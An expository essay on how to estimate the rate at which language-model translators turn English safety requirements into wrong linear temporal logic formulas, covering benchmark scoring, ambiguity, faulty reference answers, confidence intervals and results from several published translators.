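# Estimating how often language models mistranslate English requirements into temporal logic

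## From a benchmark score to the next safety requirement

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time, such as "the lift never moves with its doors open" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and engineers now also use it for control systems and robots. It is useful because software can analyse its formulas exactly. A verifier takes a model of a machine and a formula, and checks whether every behaviour the machine can produce satisfies the formula. A planner constructs behaviour that satisfies the formula.

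Most people who know what a machine ought to do cannot write LTL, so somebody has to translate their English. In the past few years, researchers have handed much of that job to language models, which produce a plausible formula for almost any sentence in seconds. The verifier then works from the formula alone. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people misread LTL, that the tool applies a property even if it is not the one its writer wanted. It therefore matters how often translated formulas are wrong, especially for safety requirements that nobody has translated before. The usual evidence is the translator's accuracy on a published benchmark, a set of English sentences with recorded answers.

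### Traces and operators

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at a given moment. Three are enough for a robot arm behind a guard door: *open* (the door opens at this step), *stop* (the arm is not moving) and *reset* (the operator resets the arm). A trace is an endless sequence of states, and each state is the set of propositions true at that step. In the traces below, {} is a state where none of the three is true, and the dots mean that the last state shown repeats forever.

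| Formula | What it requires | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| G stop ("always") | *stop* at every step | {stop} {stop} {stop} … | {stop} {stop} {} … |
| F reset ("eventually") | *reset* at some step, now or later | {} {} {reset} {} … | {} {} {} … |
| X stop ("next") | *stop* in the second state | {} {stop} {} … | {stop} {} {} … |
| stop U reset ("until") | *reset* at some step, and *stop* at every step before it | {stop} {stop} {reset} {} … | {stop} {stop} {stop} … |
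| stop W reset ("weak until") | the same, except that *reset* may never come, and then *stop* holds forever | {stop} {stop} {stop} … | {stop} {} {reset} {} … |

The until operator, U, needs an exact definition. The formula p U q holds at position i of a trace if q is true at some position k, at i or later, and p is true at every position from i up to but not including k. The arm may therefore move again at the same step as the reset. If the reset comes at position i, the formula holds there whatever the arm is doing. Weak until is shorthand for the formula (G p) or (p U q), as defined in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common kinds of requirement and their formulas.

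By convention, a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first state. Only temporal operators refer to later states, so the formula "stop", with no operator in front, is true of any trace that begins with the arm at a standstill, even if the arm never stands still again.

Some of the evidence on translation comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL. Its operators have time intervals, and its basic statements can be about measured quantities such as speed. "The arm must stop within half a second of the door opening" becomes G(open → F[0, 0.5] stop), with time in seconds. A translator working in STL can therefore also get the numbers wrong. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) treat LTL as the special case of STL in which time moves in discrete steps, and they tested one translator on both.

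### The guard door

Take the requirement "When the guard door opens, the arm must stop until the operator resets it." The intended formula is

G(open → (stop W reset)).

The formula means that whenever the door opens, the arm must be at a standstill from that step until a reset, or forever if there is no reset. The trace {} {open, stop} {stop} {reset} {} … satisfies it. The trace {} {open} {} … does not, because the door opens and the arm keeps moving.

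The formula uses W because U would also require the reset to happen, so a machine that stopped correctly but was never reset would count as faulty. English uses "until" for both operators. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar instruction, in which a robot that is at street 5 must avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. The formula there uses U, so a robot that visits street 5 must eventually reach house 4. People often confuse the two operators. In one of Greenman and colleagues' surveys, about half the students did so when translating LTL formulas into English.

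Specification Patterns has an entry for this kind of requirement, "P is true after Q until R". With the guard door's propositions, it becomes G((open and not reset) → (stop W reset)). The extra "not reset" makes no difference, since stop W reset is already true at any step where the operator resets the arm. The same traces satisfy both versions, so they are semantically equivalent and a fair marking scheme has to accept either.

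Now drop the G:

open → (stop W reset).

This formula is valid LTL. It contains all three propositions and follows the English more closely than the right formula does, because the sentence has no "always" in it. But it constrains only what happens if the door opens at the first moment. The earlier trace {} {open} {} …, where the arm ignores the door, satisfies it because the door is not opening in the first state, which makes the "if" part false and the implication true. If every run of the machine starts with the door shut and staying shut for that first step, as one would expect, then every trace the machine can produce satisfies the formula, no matter what the arm does later. A machine with no interlock would therefore pass, even though the verifier correctly checked the formula it was given.

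This is also the mistake people make most often. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short English statements into LTL, then classified the wrong answers by type. Mishandling G, usually by leaving it out, was the most common error in each of the three groups whose wrong answers they classified, and at least one answer to every question was missing a G. The students got 47% of these translations wrong. The researchers, 29 people who had met LTL before and mostly worked in formal methods, got 28% wrong. When translating from LTL to English, the researchers got 15% wrong.

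### How a sentence becomes a formula

Translation has three parts, and a translator can fail at any of them. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier work for often conflating these parts, and separates them as follows.

Lifting replaces the phrases that express basic statements with placeholders. The guard-door sentence becomes something like "When prop_1, prop_2 until prop_3". *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o making an error at this step. The lifted sentence it returns reads a little more smoothly than the original but omits the word "eventually", which the next stage needs. Words that refer back to earlier ones, such as the "it" in the guard-door sentence, can also cause errors. In the paper's example "Redirect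 the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "there" and "24th avenue" have to receive the same placeholder.

The next step is to translate the lifted sentence into the logical structure G(prop_1 → (prop_2 W prop_3)). The missing G and the choice between U and W arise in this step.

Grounding then matches each placeholder to a variable of the system. In a warehouse scenario from English, Walker and colleagues, "the glass for alcoholic beverage" must be matched to the variable wine_glass. A grounding error for the guard door would be harder to notice. The formula above assumes that *open* is true only at the step when the door opens. If an engineer instead connects it to a sensor that reads true for as long as the door stands open, the formula stays the same, but every step with the door open triggers the requirement again. If the door is still open at the step after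 a reset, the arm has to stand still until another reset, and shutting the door does not release it. This rule may be safer, but it differs from the original English requirement.

English, Walker and colleagues note that reported accuracies frequently exceed 90% but typically cover only the middle part, lifted translation, where the translator starts from placeholders and nobody checks the match to a real system.

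The oldest translators are rule-based. They use a hand-written grammar to parse a restricted form of English, or match the sentence to a stock pattern. Fine-tuned translators are language models with further training on pairs of sentences and formulas. Chen and colleagues trained Google's T5 model on about 28,000 lifted pairs. Prompted translators use a general-purpose model without further training, giving it instructions and a few worked examples. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used two examples and had the model list which phrase produced which piece of the formula, so that a user could correct the pieces. Any model whose answers vary can also run several times on the same sentence, and *nl2spec* takes a vote over such runs. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one symbol at a time, samples many answers for each symbol, and treats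 their frequencies as a rough measure of confidence. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) collects formulas from several generators, computes traces on which the candidates disagree, and feeds those traces back for another attempt. The kinds overlap, and new ones keep appearing. In Schön and colleagues' translator, a small classifier picks the parts of the formula from fixed options, without generating text.

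### The inference

High scores are easy to find in this literature. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy above 95% in all five domains they tried. Their lifted model reached 97.52% on sentences that GPT-3 had helped to write, and 90.12% on sentences from volunteers. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the lifted results on the benchmark of English, Walker and colleagues as roughly 95% to 100%. But a translator's 95% benchmark score does not by itself mean that its formula for a new requirement, such as one for a guard door, has a 95% chance of being right.

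The two halves of that sentence are about different quantities. Bayat and colleagues define the benchmark score, which they call the success rate, as

$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[T(s_i) \equiv \varphi_i\big].$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the benchmark's sentences, $T(s_i)$ is the translator's formula for the i-th sentence, and $\varphi_i$ is the reference formula, recorded as the correct answer. The bracket is 1 if the two formulas are equivalent and 0 if not, so SR is the fraction of the benchmark's $N$ sentences for which they are equivalent.

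The probability is another matter. Schön and colleagues model the instructions that a system will receive, together with the formulas their users have in mind, as a random pair $(S, \Phi)$, and define accuracy as

$$P\big(T(S) \equiv \Phi\big).$$

They add that the reference formula in a data set has to serve as the intended one, and that accuracy depends on the distribution of instructions and their intended formulas, so one can only estimate it. Even then, accuracy is a rate over all the instructions that might arrive, while the person with the guard door has only one instruction.

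Getting from SR to a probability for that one formula takes four premises.

1. The benchmark's answers match what authors mean. If a reference formula has U where the sentence's author meant W, a translator earns its point by making the same mistake, and loses it by being right.

2. The benchmark has enough independent items. A score over a few dozen sentences could be some way off the rate on all sentences of that sort. Independence comes into it because many benchmarks produce their items from templates, by putting new propositions into the same sentence and formula. A hundred sentences about a hundred different doors may amount to one test.

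3. The new requirement resembles the benchmark's items, and the translator is unchanged. "Unchanged" covers the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings, and also the task: a score for lifted translation belongs to a translator that somebody else supplies with placeholders.

4. The average rate applies to the single case. This does not follow from the other three. Imagine a translator that always succeeds on sentences with one temporal operator and always fails on nested ones, and a stream of requirements in which one in twenty is nested. Its accuracy is 95%, on the benchmark and in use. But the guard-door sentence is nested, and anyone who knew the pattern would give its formula no chance at all. Premise 4 amounts to saying that nothing visible about the requirement or the output sets this case apart from the average.

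Much recent work tries to repair premises 3 and 4. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, object that benchmark accuracy describes average performance and doesn't show whether an individual translation is correct. To address premise 4, they give each formula a confidence score. One model turns the formula back into English and another judges how well the result agrees with the original sentence; separately, they check how far repeated translations agree with one another. A conformal method then uses translations with known outcomes to set a cutoff on such a score. This gives a stated error rate for new requirements, assuming they come from the same source as the known ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues state the goal as a success rate of at least 1 − α over instructions from an unknown distribution, where the user chooses α. To address premise 3, Wang and colleagues add a test that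 rejects unfamiliar-looking sentences before translation.

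## What counts as a wrong translation

Premise 1 was that a benchmark's recorded answers match what authors mean. It can fail because the rule for comparing a formula with the reference is too strict or too lax, because the English has more than one meaning, or because the reference is wrong. All three problems occur in published benchmarks.

### Comparing a formula with the reference

The simplest rule is exact match, which counts a formula as right only if it is the same string as the reference, usually after tidying spaces and symbols. This rule never passes a formula that differs in meaning from the reference, because identical strings have identical meanings. But it rejects many formulas that mean the same thing but are written differently, such as the catalogue version of the guard-door formula, with its redundant "not reset".

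Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tested translation into ATL\*, a relative of LTL that can also express what a group of agents can bring about, in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*. Without worked examples, 21.3% of GPT-5.4's translations matched the reference exactly. Accuracy was 69.4% when translations that a language model judged to have the same meaning as the reference also counted as correct. The error rate on the same outputs is therefore 79% or 31%, depending on the rule.

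Semantic equivalence is the better standard, and software can decide it exactly for LTL. Bayat and colleagues do this with a software library called Spot. The method uses Büchi automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a trace one step at a time. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading it. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

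To compare formulas φ and ψ, the software builds an automaton for "φ and not ψ" and searches for a trace that the automaton accepts. Because the automaton is finite, such a trace exists only if a path leads from a starting state to an accepting state and a loop leads from that accepting state back to itself. An ordinary graph search either finds the path and the loop or rules them out. If it finds them, the path followed by endless repetitions of the loop is a trace that satisfies φ and violates ψ. The software then repeats the search for "ψ and not φ". If neither search finds a trace, the formulas are equivalent.

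In the guard-door example, φ is the intended formula, G(open → (stop W reset)), and ψ is the same formula without G. The first search finds nothing, because a requirement that holds at every step also holds at the first one. The second can return {} {open} {} …, the earlier trace in which the arm ignores the door. Its path is {} {open} and its loop is the empty state.

Some equivalence checks are less thorough. Wang and colleagues use a checker that puts both formulas into a standard form and compares the results. It allows for differences in operand order and for De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (p and q)" into "not p or not q". Such rules would not remove the redundant "not reset", so the checker would presumably still count the catalogue formula as an error. It is unknown how many of the errors they measured are of this kind.

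A third approach skips the comparison of formulas and tests the translation on sample traces. English, Walker and colleagues supply one satisfying and one violating trace with every benchmark item, and suggest that agreement on such traces could replace comparison with the reference formula. Suppose the guard door came with these two:

- satisfying: {open, stop} {stop} {reset} {} …
- violating: {open} {} …

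Several different formulas classify both traces correctly.

| Translator's formula | Same string as the reference | Equivalent to it | Right on both traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| G((open and not reset) → (stop W reset)) | no | yes | yes |
| open → (stop W reset) | no | no | yes |
| G(open → (stop U reset)) | no | no | yes |
| G(open → stop) | no | no | yes |

The formula in the last row drops the reset and still passes. Two more traces, one where the door opens late and one where nobody ever resets the arm, would catch the formulas in the second and third rows, but someone has to think of them. The trace test did better in the results of English, Walker and colleagues. Across three translation systems and three scenarios, the share of formulas that were right on both traces equalled the share that matched the reference in eight cases out of nine, and was 0.7 points higher in the ninth. But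 many of the errors there came from grounding, where the formula contains the wrong variable. Almost any trace will expose a wrong variable, so these errors are easier to catch than a missing G.

Identical formulas are equivalent, and equivalent formulas agree on every trace. So on the same outputs, exact match gives an error rate at least as high as equivalence does, and equivalence gives one at least as high as sample traces do.

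A language model acting as judge can't be ranked in that order, because it can both accept wrong translations and reject correct ones. It can still be useful, because an equivalence check needs both formulas to have the same propositions. If the reference has *discharged* and the translation has *patient_discharged*, Spot will treat them as unrelated variables. Lifted benchmarks avoid the problem by supplying placeholders. Aruta and colleagues worked with sentences that had no fixed vocabulary, so they used six models to judge whether each translation preserved the meaning of the reference, and compared the verdicts with those of two experts on 599 translations.

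The judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.16 for GPT-5.2 to 0.59 for Llama-3.3-70B. The sample deliberately contained many disputed cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. Most of the disagreement came from renamed propositions like *patient_discharged*, which the instructions told the judges to accept but two of the GPT models tended to reject. When both of those models rejected a translation that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and disagreed with it 26 times. The choice of judge also changes the score a great deal. GPT-5.4's translations, made with worked examples in the prompt, scored 85.6% with Llama as the judge and 63.4% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

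### The direction of an error

If a formula differs from the intended one, the two automaton searches also show how. If only the second search finds a trace, the translation is too weak and allows everything the author wanted to allow, and more. If only the first finds one, the translation is too strong and rules out behaviour that the author would accept. If both do, neither formula implies the other.

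| Translation of the guard-door sentence | Compared with the intended formula | A trace that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| open → (stop W reset) | too weak | {} {open} {} …: the arm ignores a door that opens late |
| G(open → (stop U reset)) | too strong | {open, stop} {stop} {stop} …: the arm waits forever for a reset |
| open → (stop U reset) | neither implies the other | both of the traces above |

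For a safety requirement these are very different mistakes. With the second formula, a verifier may reject a perfectly good machine, but it will normally produce a trace to justify the rejection. An engineer who looks at that trace sees an arm standing still beside an open door, and has a good chance of realizing that the formula is at fault. With the first formula, the verifier reports success and there is no trace to look at. (The dangers swap places if the formula describes what the verifier may assume about the machine's surroundings. An assumption that is too strong can hide real faults.)

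Translators make errors in every direction. Cosler and colleagues give the example "whenever a holds, b holds as well", which their tool turned into G(a and b). That is too strong, since it requires *a* to hold all the time. A case from Wang and colleagues goes both ways. The sentence is about prop_2 holding on condition that prop_1 does, and ends "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The reference is G(prop_1 → G[3, 12] prop_2), so each occurrence of prop_1 starts its own window. The translator produced G[3, 12](prop_1 → prop_2), with one window for the whole trace. If prop_1 happens at time 20, only the reference requires anything to follow. If it happens at time 5, the translation requires prop_2 at that very moment, and the reference doesn't require it until time 8. (The English is poor enough that one could defend the translator.)

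The classification is awkward for G(open → stop), because neither it nor the intended formula implies the other. G(open → stop) is too weak in that it allows the arm to start moving again one step after the door opens. It is also too strong in the trace {open, reset} {} …, where the operator resets the arm at the same step as the door opens. The intended formula allows the arm to move at that step, and G(open → stop) does not. Almost all the danger comes from the movement that G(open → stop) wrongly allows, so a useful report would list the kinds of behaviour each formula allows as well as giving the label.

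A single error rate doesn't show whether the wrong translations are too strong or too weak. Two translators could each get 40 of 1,000 requirements wrong, one by always writing U for W and the other by always dropping G. Both would score 96%, but the first would be much safer for checking guard doors. Wang and colleagues break down some errors by kind. On their simplest LTL sentences, 52.9% of GPT-5.2's errors were confused operators and 41.9% were mistakes of scope or nesting. This breakdown is informative but doesn't settle the direction, because confusing operators can weaken a requirement (F for an outer G) or strengthen it (G for an outer F). An evaluation that already runs the full equivalence check could report direction with almost no extra work.

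### Sentences with more than one meaning

Calling a translation wrong assumes that there is an intended formula to compare it with. Whoever writes a requirement usually means something definite, but the sentence may not determine what they meant.

The clearest evidence comes from a small data set that Cosler and colleagues collected in 2023. They asked five experts for sentences that would be hard for a translation model, each with its LTL formula. The sentences could have any grammatical form, with at most five propositions, *a* to *e*. The researchers judged at least nine of the 36 resulting pairs to be ambiguous, but they counted a translation as right only if it matched what the expert had meant. By that rule Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, got 16 of the 36 right, or 44%. A more generous rule would accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. If Codex failed on all nine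 ambiguous sentences but gave another reasonable reading each time, it would have scored 25 out of 36, or 69%, under the generous rule. Its actual score under that rule could be anywhere from 44% to 69%.

One of the nine is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." At least four readings are possible:

- G(a → (b or X b)): *b* now or at the next step. This is what the expert meant.
- G(a → X X b): *b* exactly two steps later. This is what the tool produced.
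- G(a → (X b or X X b)): *b* at one of the next two steps.
- G(a → (X b and X X b)): *b* at both of them.

Many readers would probably choose one of the last two readings, but neither the expert nor the tool did. The last reading implies all the others, so it would be the cautious guess for a safety requirement. Neither the expert's reading nor the tool's implies the other.

Some ambiguities are harmless. Cosler and colleagues also give "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which has two bracketings: (a U b) or (G a), and a U (b or G a). They had to add brackets to get from their tool's answer to the expert's, but the two formulas are equivalent. If *a* holds up to some step and always from that step on, it has held all along, so both formulas mean a W b. An equivalence check shows that this "or" needs no clarification.

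An unstated "always" is a more serious problem, because published examples treat it inconsistently. One lifted sentence in the benchmark of English, Walker and colleagues begins "If prop_1 holds and prop_2 holds next" and requires prop_3 one step later. Nothing in it corresponds to "always", yet the reference formula starts with G. Bayat and colleagues' prompt gives prop_1 → G prop_2 as the model answer for a similar sentence, "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold". This formula has no outer G, so it applies only if prop_1 is true at the first step. Cosler and colleagues' data set, which English, Walker and colleagues used as the starting point for theirs, also has a sentence starting "If b holds then" whose formula lacks an outer G.

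Whether leaving out G counts as an error therefore depends on the benchmark, even though the same omission makes the guard-door formula useless. A model with further training on one benchmark can learn its convention, but a model given only a prompt may follow the wrong one. Wang and colleagues list "convention errors" among the mistakes that their scores often fail to detect. Somebody who writes a safety rule beginning with "if" or "when" nearly always means it to apply every time. A translator trained on examples that omit G would score well on a benchmark that also omits it, but its formulas would be too weak for real requirements.

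Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss the problem openly in a footnote. Their example is an instruction to keep out of region 5 until the robot gets to street 4, "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". In the reading they chose as correct, the delivery can happen at any time. In the other, the robot has to make the delivery after reaching street 4. Write D for the delivery formula, and the two are

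$$(\neg \mathit{region5}\ U\ \mathit{street4}) \wedge F D \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg \mathit{region5}\ U\ (\mathit{street4} \wedge F D).$$

The second formula implies the first, so a robot that follows the "wrong" formula also satisfies the "right" one, but the translation still counts as an error. Sundarsingh and colleagues add that another user might mean the second reading, which would be a distribution shift because their guarantee covers only the interpretations of the people who supplied the known answers.

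Aruta and colleagues score one family of ambiguous sentences differently. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do this alone, or that the rovers can do it as a team. Their data set records a formula for each reading, and a translator has to produce both to be marked correct. A translator that returns only the reading the sentence's author intended would fail here but pass under Cosler and colleagues' policy, so error rates measured under the two policies are not comparable.

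Ambiguity also sets a limit that no translator can beat. In the notation of Schön and colleagues, where *S* is a random sentence and Φ the formula its author had in mind, any translator *T* that sees only the sentence satisfies

$$P\big(T(S) \equiv \Phi \mid S = s\big) \;\le\; \max_{\varphi} P\big(\Phi \equiv \varphi \mid S = s\big).$$

The right-hand side is the share of authors who mean the most popular reading of *s*. Suppose eight of every ten engineers who write the guard-door sentence mean W, and two mean U because they want a stuck arm to count as a fault. The best possible translator answers W and is wrong for two of the ten. A benchmark with one recorded answer per sentence cannot show this error rate. If the recorded answer is W, the translator gets full marks.

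### Faulty answer keys

Some reference formulas are wrong under any sensible reading. Cosler and colleagues list five sentences they could not get their tool to translate within three attempts. For three of them, the reference formula doesn't fit the sentence.

One of the three sentences is "a releases b". Under this standard operator, *b* must hold up to and including the step where *a* becomes true, or forever if *a* never does. The reference formula, (b U (b and not a)) or (G b), has a "not" that should not be there. The trace {b} {} {} … satisfies it, although *b* stops holding and *a* never becomes true. The other two sentences share the reference formula "not G not (a and X a)", which means that *a* holds at some two steps in a row. One of them requires *a* to hold again within two steps whenever it fails, and the other allows "not a" to hold for at most two steps. The trace {a} {a}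 {} {} … satisfies the formula, but *a* fails at the third step and never holds again. A correct translation of any of the three sentences would not have been equivalent to its reference formula.

Three out of 36 is about 8%, which is a lot for a data set written by experts. English, Walker and colleagues built most of their sentence patterns from the same 36 pairs, so any faults they did not correct will recur in every item made from those patterns.

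In larger collections, some faults can be found by looking for entries that contradict each other. Wang and colleagues report that the data of Chen and colleagues contains 114 instruction strings paired with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that gives one answer per sentence will be marked wrong at least once for each of these strings. If that count covers the whole collection of about 28,000 pairs, these unavoidable errors amount to only about 0.4%. But looking for contradictions can't reveal a wrong or arbitrary reference for a sentence that occurs only once.

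Bayat and colleagues started from the formulas, so in their benchmark only the English can be wrong. They generated formulas at random, turned each into stilted English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the result. Because a paraphrase can differ in meaning from its formula, the researchers reviewed the paraphrases by hand and rewrote 29.3% of them. The tested models' average success rate then rose by 9.28 percentage points without worked examples and by 10.65 points with them. For comparison, the two best models were less than five points apart on the test without examples.

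But they reviewed only the paraphrases for which every model had failed to produce the reference formula. This is a sensible way to find faulty paraphrases with little effort, but it finds only some of them. Suppose a paraphrase has lost the word "eventually". Four models translate the paraphrase correctly, and the fifth misreads it in a way that happens to produce the reference formula. Because one model matched the reference, nobody reviews the paraphrase. The scoring then counts the fifth model's mistranslation as correct and the other four translations as wrong.

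The review can therefore turn failures into successes but can't remove an undeserved success, which biases scores upwards. The remaining faults also lower the scores of models that translate the sentence correctly, so any one model's score could end up too high or too low. The rewriting may have another effect if people who repair a confusing paraphrase tend to make it more explicit than the sentences engineers write. Reviewing a random sample of all the paraphrases, including those that every model got right, would show how many faults remain.

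People write and check these references, and people often misread LTL. Greenman and colleagues found several misconceptions in three written surveys and a fourth round in which people talked through their answers. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports a later series of surveys that again found mistakes, even among experts.

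Until is a good example of how this happens. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares two readings of "x U y". In one, *x* is true until *y* becomes true. In the other, *x* must also become false at that moment. LTL uses the first, but English often suggests the second ("the light stays red until the train has passed"). Someone who assumes the second will write "red U passed" for a light that has to change, and the formula will be too weak, because a light that stays red forever satisfies it as long as the train passes.

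Mistakes in such surveys are a poor guide to the share of faulty references in a benchmark, because survey participants work alone, whereas benchmark authors can take their time and check one another's formulas. The checking is not always strict, though. Three reviewers went through Aruta and colleagues' 1,100 pairs, and no comment from a reviewer counted as approval. Experts can judge consistently. The two who audited the judges' verdicts in that project agreed on 99.5% of them. They discussed their three disagreements and settled two, deciding both times that the translation was right and the stricter first verdict was wrong.

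### How far a faulty key can move the error rate

The effect of faulty references on the measured error has simple limits. Let *d* be the error that a benchmark reports, which is the share of sentences on which the translator's formula disagrees with the reference. Let *r* be the share on which the reference disagrees with what the author meant. Let *e* be the true error, which is the share on which the translator's formula disagrees with what the author meant. Each sentence falls into one of four groups.

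- The translator agrees with the reference, and the reference is right. Then the translation is right.
- The translator agrees with the reference, and the reference is wrong. Then the translation is wrong too.
- The translator disagrees with the reference, and the reference is right. Then the translation is wrong.
- The translator disagrees with the reference, and the reference is wrong. Then the translation may be right, or it may be wrong in some other way.

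A true error therefore needs a disagreement, a faulty reference or both, so *e* is at most *d* + *r*. And whenever exactly one of the two occurs, the translation is certainly wrong. The two shares can cancel out only where they overlap, which leaves at least the difference between them:

$$|d - r| \;\le\; e \;\le\; d + r.$$

If a translator has a measured error rate of 2% on a benchmark where 5% of the references are wrong, its true error rate is higher than measured, between 3% and 7%. In 1,000 sentences, the translator disagrees with the reference on 20, and 50 references are wrong. At best, all 20 disagreements fall on wrong references and the translator is right each time. It still matches the other 30 wrong references, so its true error rate is 3%. At worst, none of the disagreements fall on wrong references, so the translator is wrong on 70 sentences, or 7%.

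A model trained on the same collection is likely to reproduce many of the faults, because it has seen the same sentence patterns with the same wrong formulas. Wang and colleagues put the error of Chen and colleagues' trained T5 model at about 2%, so even a small share of faulty references matters for a model like that. A prompted model has not seen the key. If it never reproduces a faulty reference, every fault shows up as a disagreement and the true error lies between *d* − *r* and *d*, so its benchmark score is no better than its true accuracy and may be worse. Comparing a trained model with a prompted one on a faulty key therefore favours the trained one.

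The argument depends on full semantic equivalence, which guarantees that if the translation matches the reference and the reference matches the meaning, then the translation matches the meaning. Agreement on two sample traces or a judge's opinion does not support that inference. The bound covers only the sentences in the benchmark.

Its main practical difficulty is estimating *r*, which benchmark authors seldom do. The conflicting strings in Chen and colleagues' data give only a minimum for *r*, and the 29.3% in Bayat and colleagues' data comes from a selective review and includes faults that have since been repaired. A few faulty references make little difference to the conclusion when *d* is around 40%. They could account for much of a *d* of 2%, and an audit of randomly chosen items would be needed to find out.

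### Asking the author

One could object that much of this is unfair to translators. If a sentence has two meanings, the sentence is at fault, and a good translator would ask the author which one they meant. On this view, ambiguous sentences should not count towards the error rate.

Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) note in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models and Model Checkers* that even "signal READY holds" can mean READY, X READY, G READY or READY ↔ X READY. For one part of a hardware bus specification, GPT-4 produced over 100,000 different candidate formulas. Their system breaks a long specification into small pieces and has a person approve the translation of each. For another part of the same bus, a person checked 96 pieces and corrected 18 formulas and 11 of the divisions into pieces. Cosler and colleagues corrected the translations of 15 of the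 20 sentences that Codex had got wrong, using at most three rounds of user corrections per sentence.

Those 15 corrections show that a person who knows the right answer can guide the tool to it. The researchers knew what the experts had meant, so the result is weaker evidence of whether an ordinary author would have noticed an error. People also often misread LTL, so it is better to ask about behaviour than to put the question in LTL. For the guard door, the translator could ask, "If nobody ever resets the arm, is that a fault?" Anyone who understands the machine can answer, and their answer determines whether the formula needs U or W.

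A clarifying question should not count as an error. But a translator that returns a formula without asking has chosen one reading, and the verifier will use that formula even if the English was ambiguous. If the formula isn't what the author meant, it is wrong in the sense that matters for safety. Leaving all ambiguous sentences out of the count would also reward a translator for missing the ambiguity, which is when a question would have helped most. It is fairer to report separately how many formulas were right, how many were wrong and how many sentences the translator asked about. The last number is needed because a translator could avoid every error by asking about every sentence.

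## How precisely a benchmark measures an error rate

Premise 2 was that the benchmark has enough independent items. Even if the answer key is perfect and the new requirement comes from the same source as the benchmark's sentences, the score can differ from the translator's true accuracy, because the benchmark contains only some of the sentences the source could have produced. The likely size of the difference depends on the number of independent items, which can be far smaller than the number of sentences.

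### Confidence intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. If a translator gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent sentences right, the standard error of its score and the usual 95% confidence interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

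A score of 950 out of 1,000 gives an accuracy of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.4 points. A score of 95 out of 100 gives the same accuracy, with an interval of plus or minus 4.3 points. The 95% confidence level means that if someone drew many benchmarks from the same source and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve around the true accuracy, which is a poor approximation for small benchmarks and for scores close to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known accuracies. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula performs worst on a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, even after only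 three questions.

Two older methods avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from that accuracy instead of from the score. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one, because the Clopper–Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary.

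### VLTL-Bench

English and colleagues generated the thousands of sentences in VLTL-Bench from 43 templates. They based 36 of the templates on pairs that Cosler and colleagues had collected from experts, and the other seven on pairs they wrote themselves. They also defined three scenarios, each with its own actions and objects: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights.

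To make an item, a program picks actions and objects at random, picks a template that needs no more propositions than these supply, and fills it in. The formula might contain deliver(bench, loading_dock) where the sentence has "drop off the long chair to the loading dock". The program fills in the two sample traces the same way. The researchers then removed sentences that GPT-4o flagged as nonsensical. This left 22,080 items, a little over 7,300 per scenario, from 43 templates.

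They tested each stage of translation separately, then combined the best components. For grounding, a model had to produce a dictionary that matched every placeholder in a sentence to the right action and objects. NL2TL is Chen and colleagues' trained T5 translator, and *nl2spec* is Cosler and colleagues' prompted translator.

| Accuracy (%) | Warehouse | Search and rescue | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
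| Lifted translation, NL2TL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lifted translation, *nl2spec* with GPT-4.1-mini | 88.4 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Grounding, single propositions, best result | 34.4 | 82.3 | 69.5 |
| Grounding, complete dictionaries, best result | 13.0 | 68.6 | 51.4 |
| End to end, NL2TL | 46.2 | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| End to end, *nl2spec* | 29.6 | 34.8 | 33.6 |

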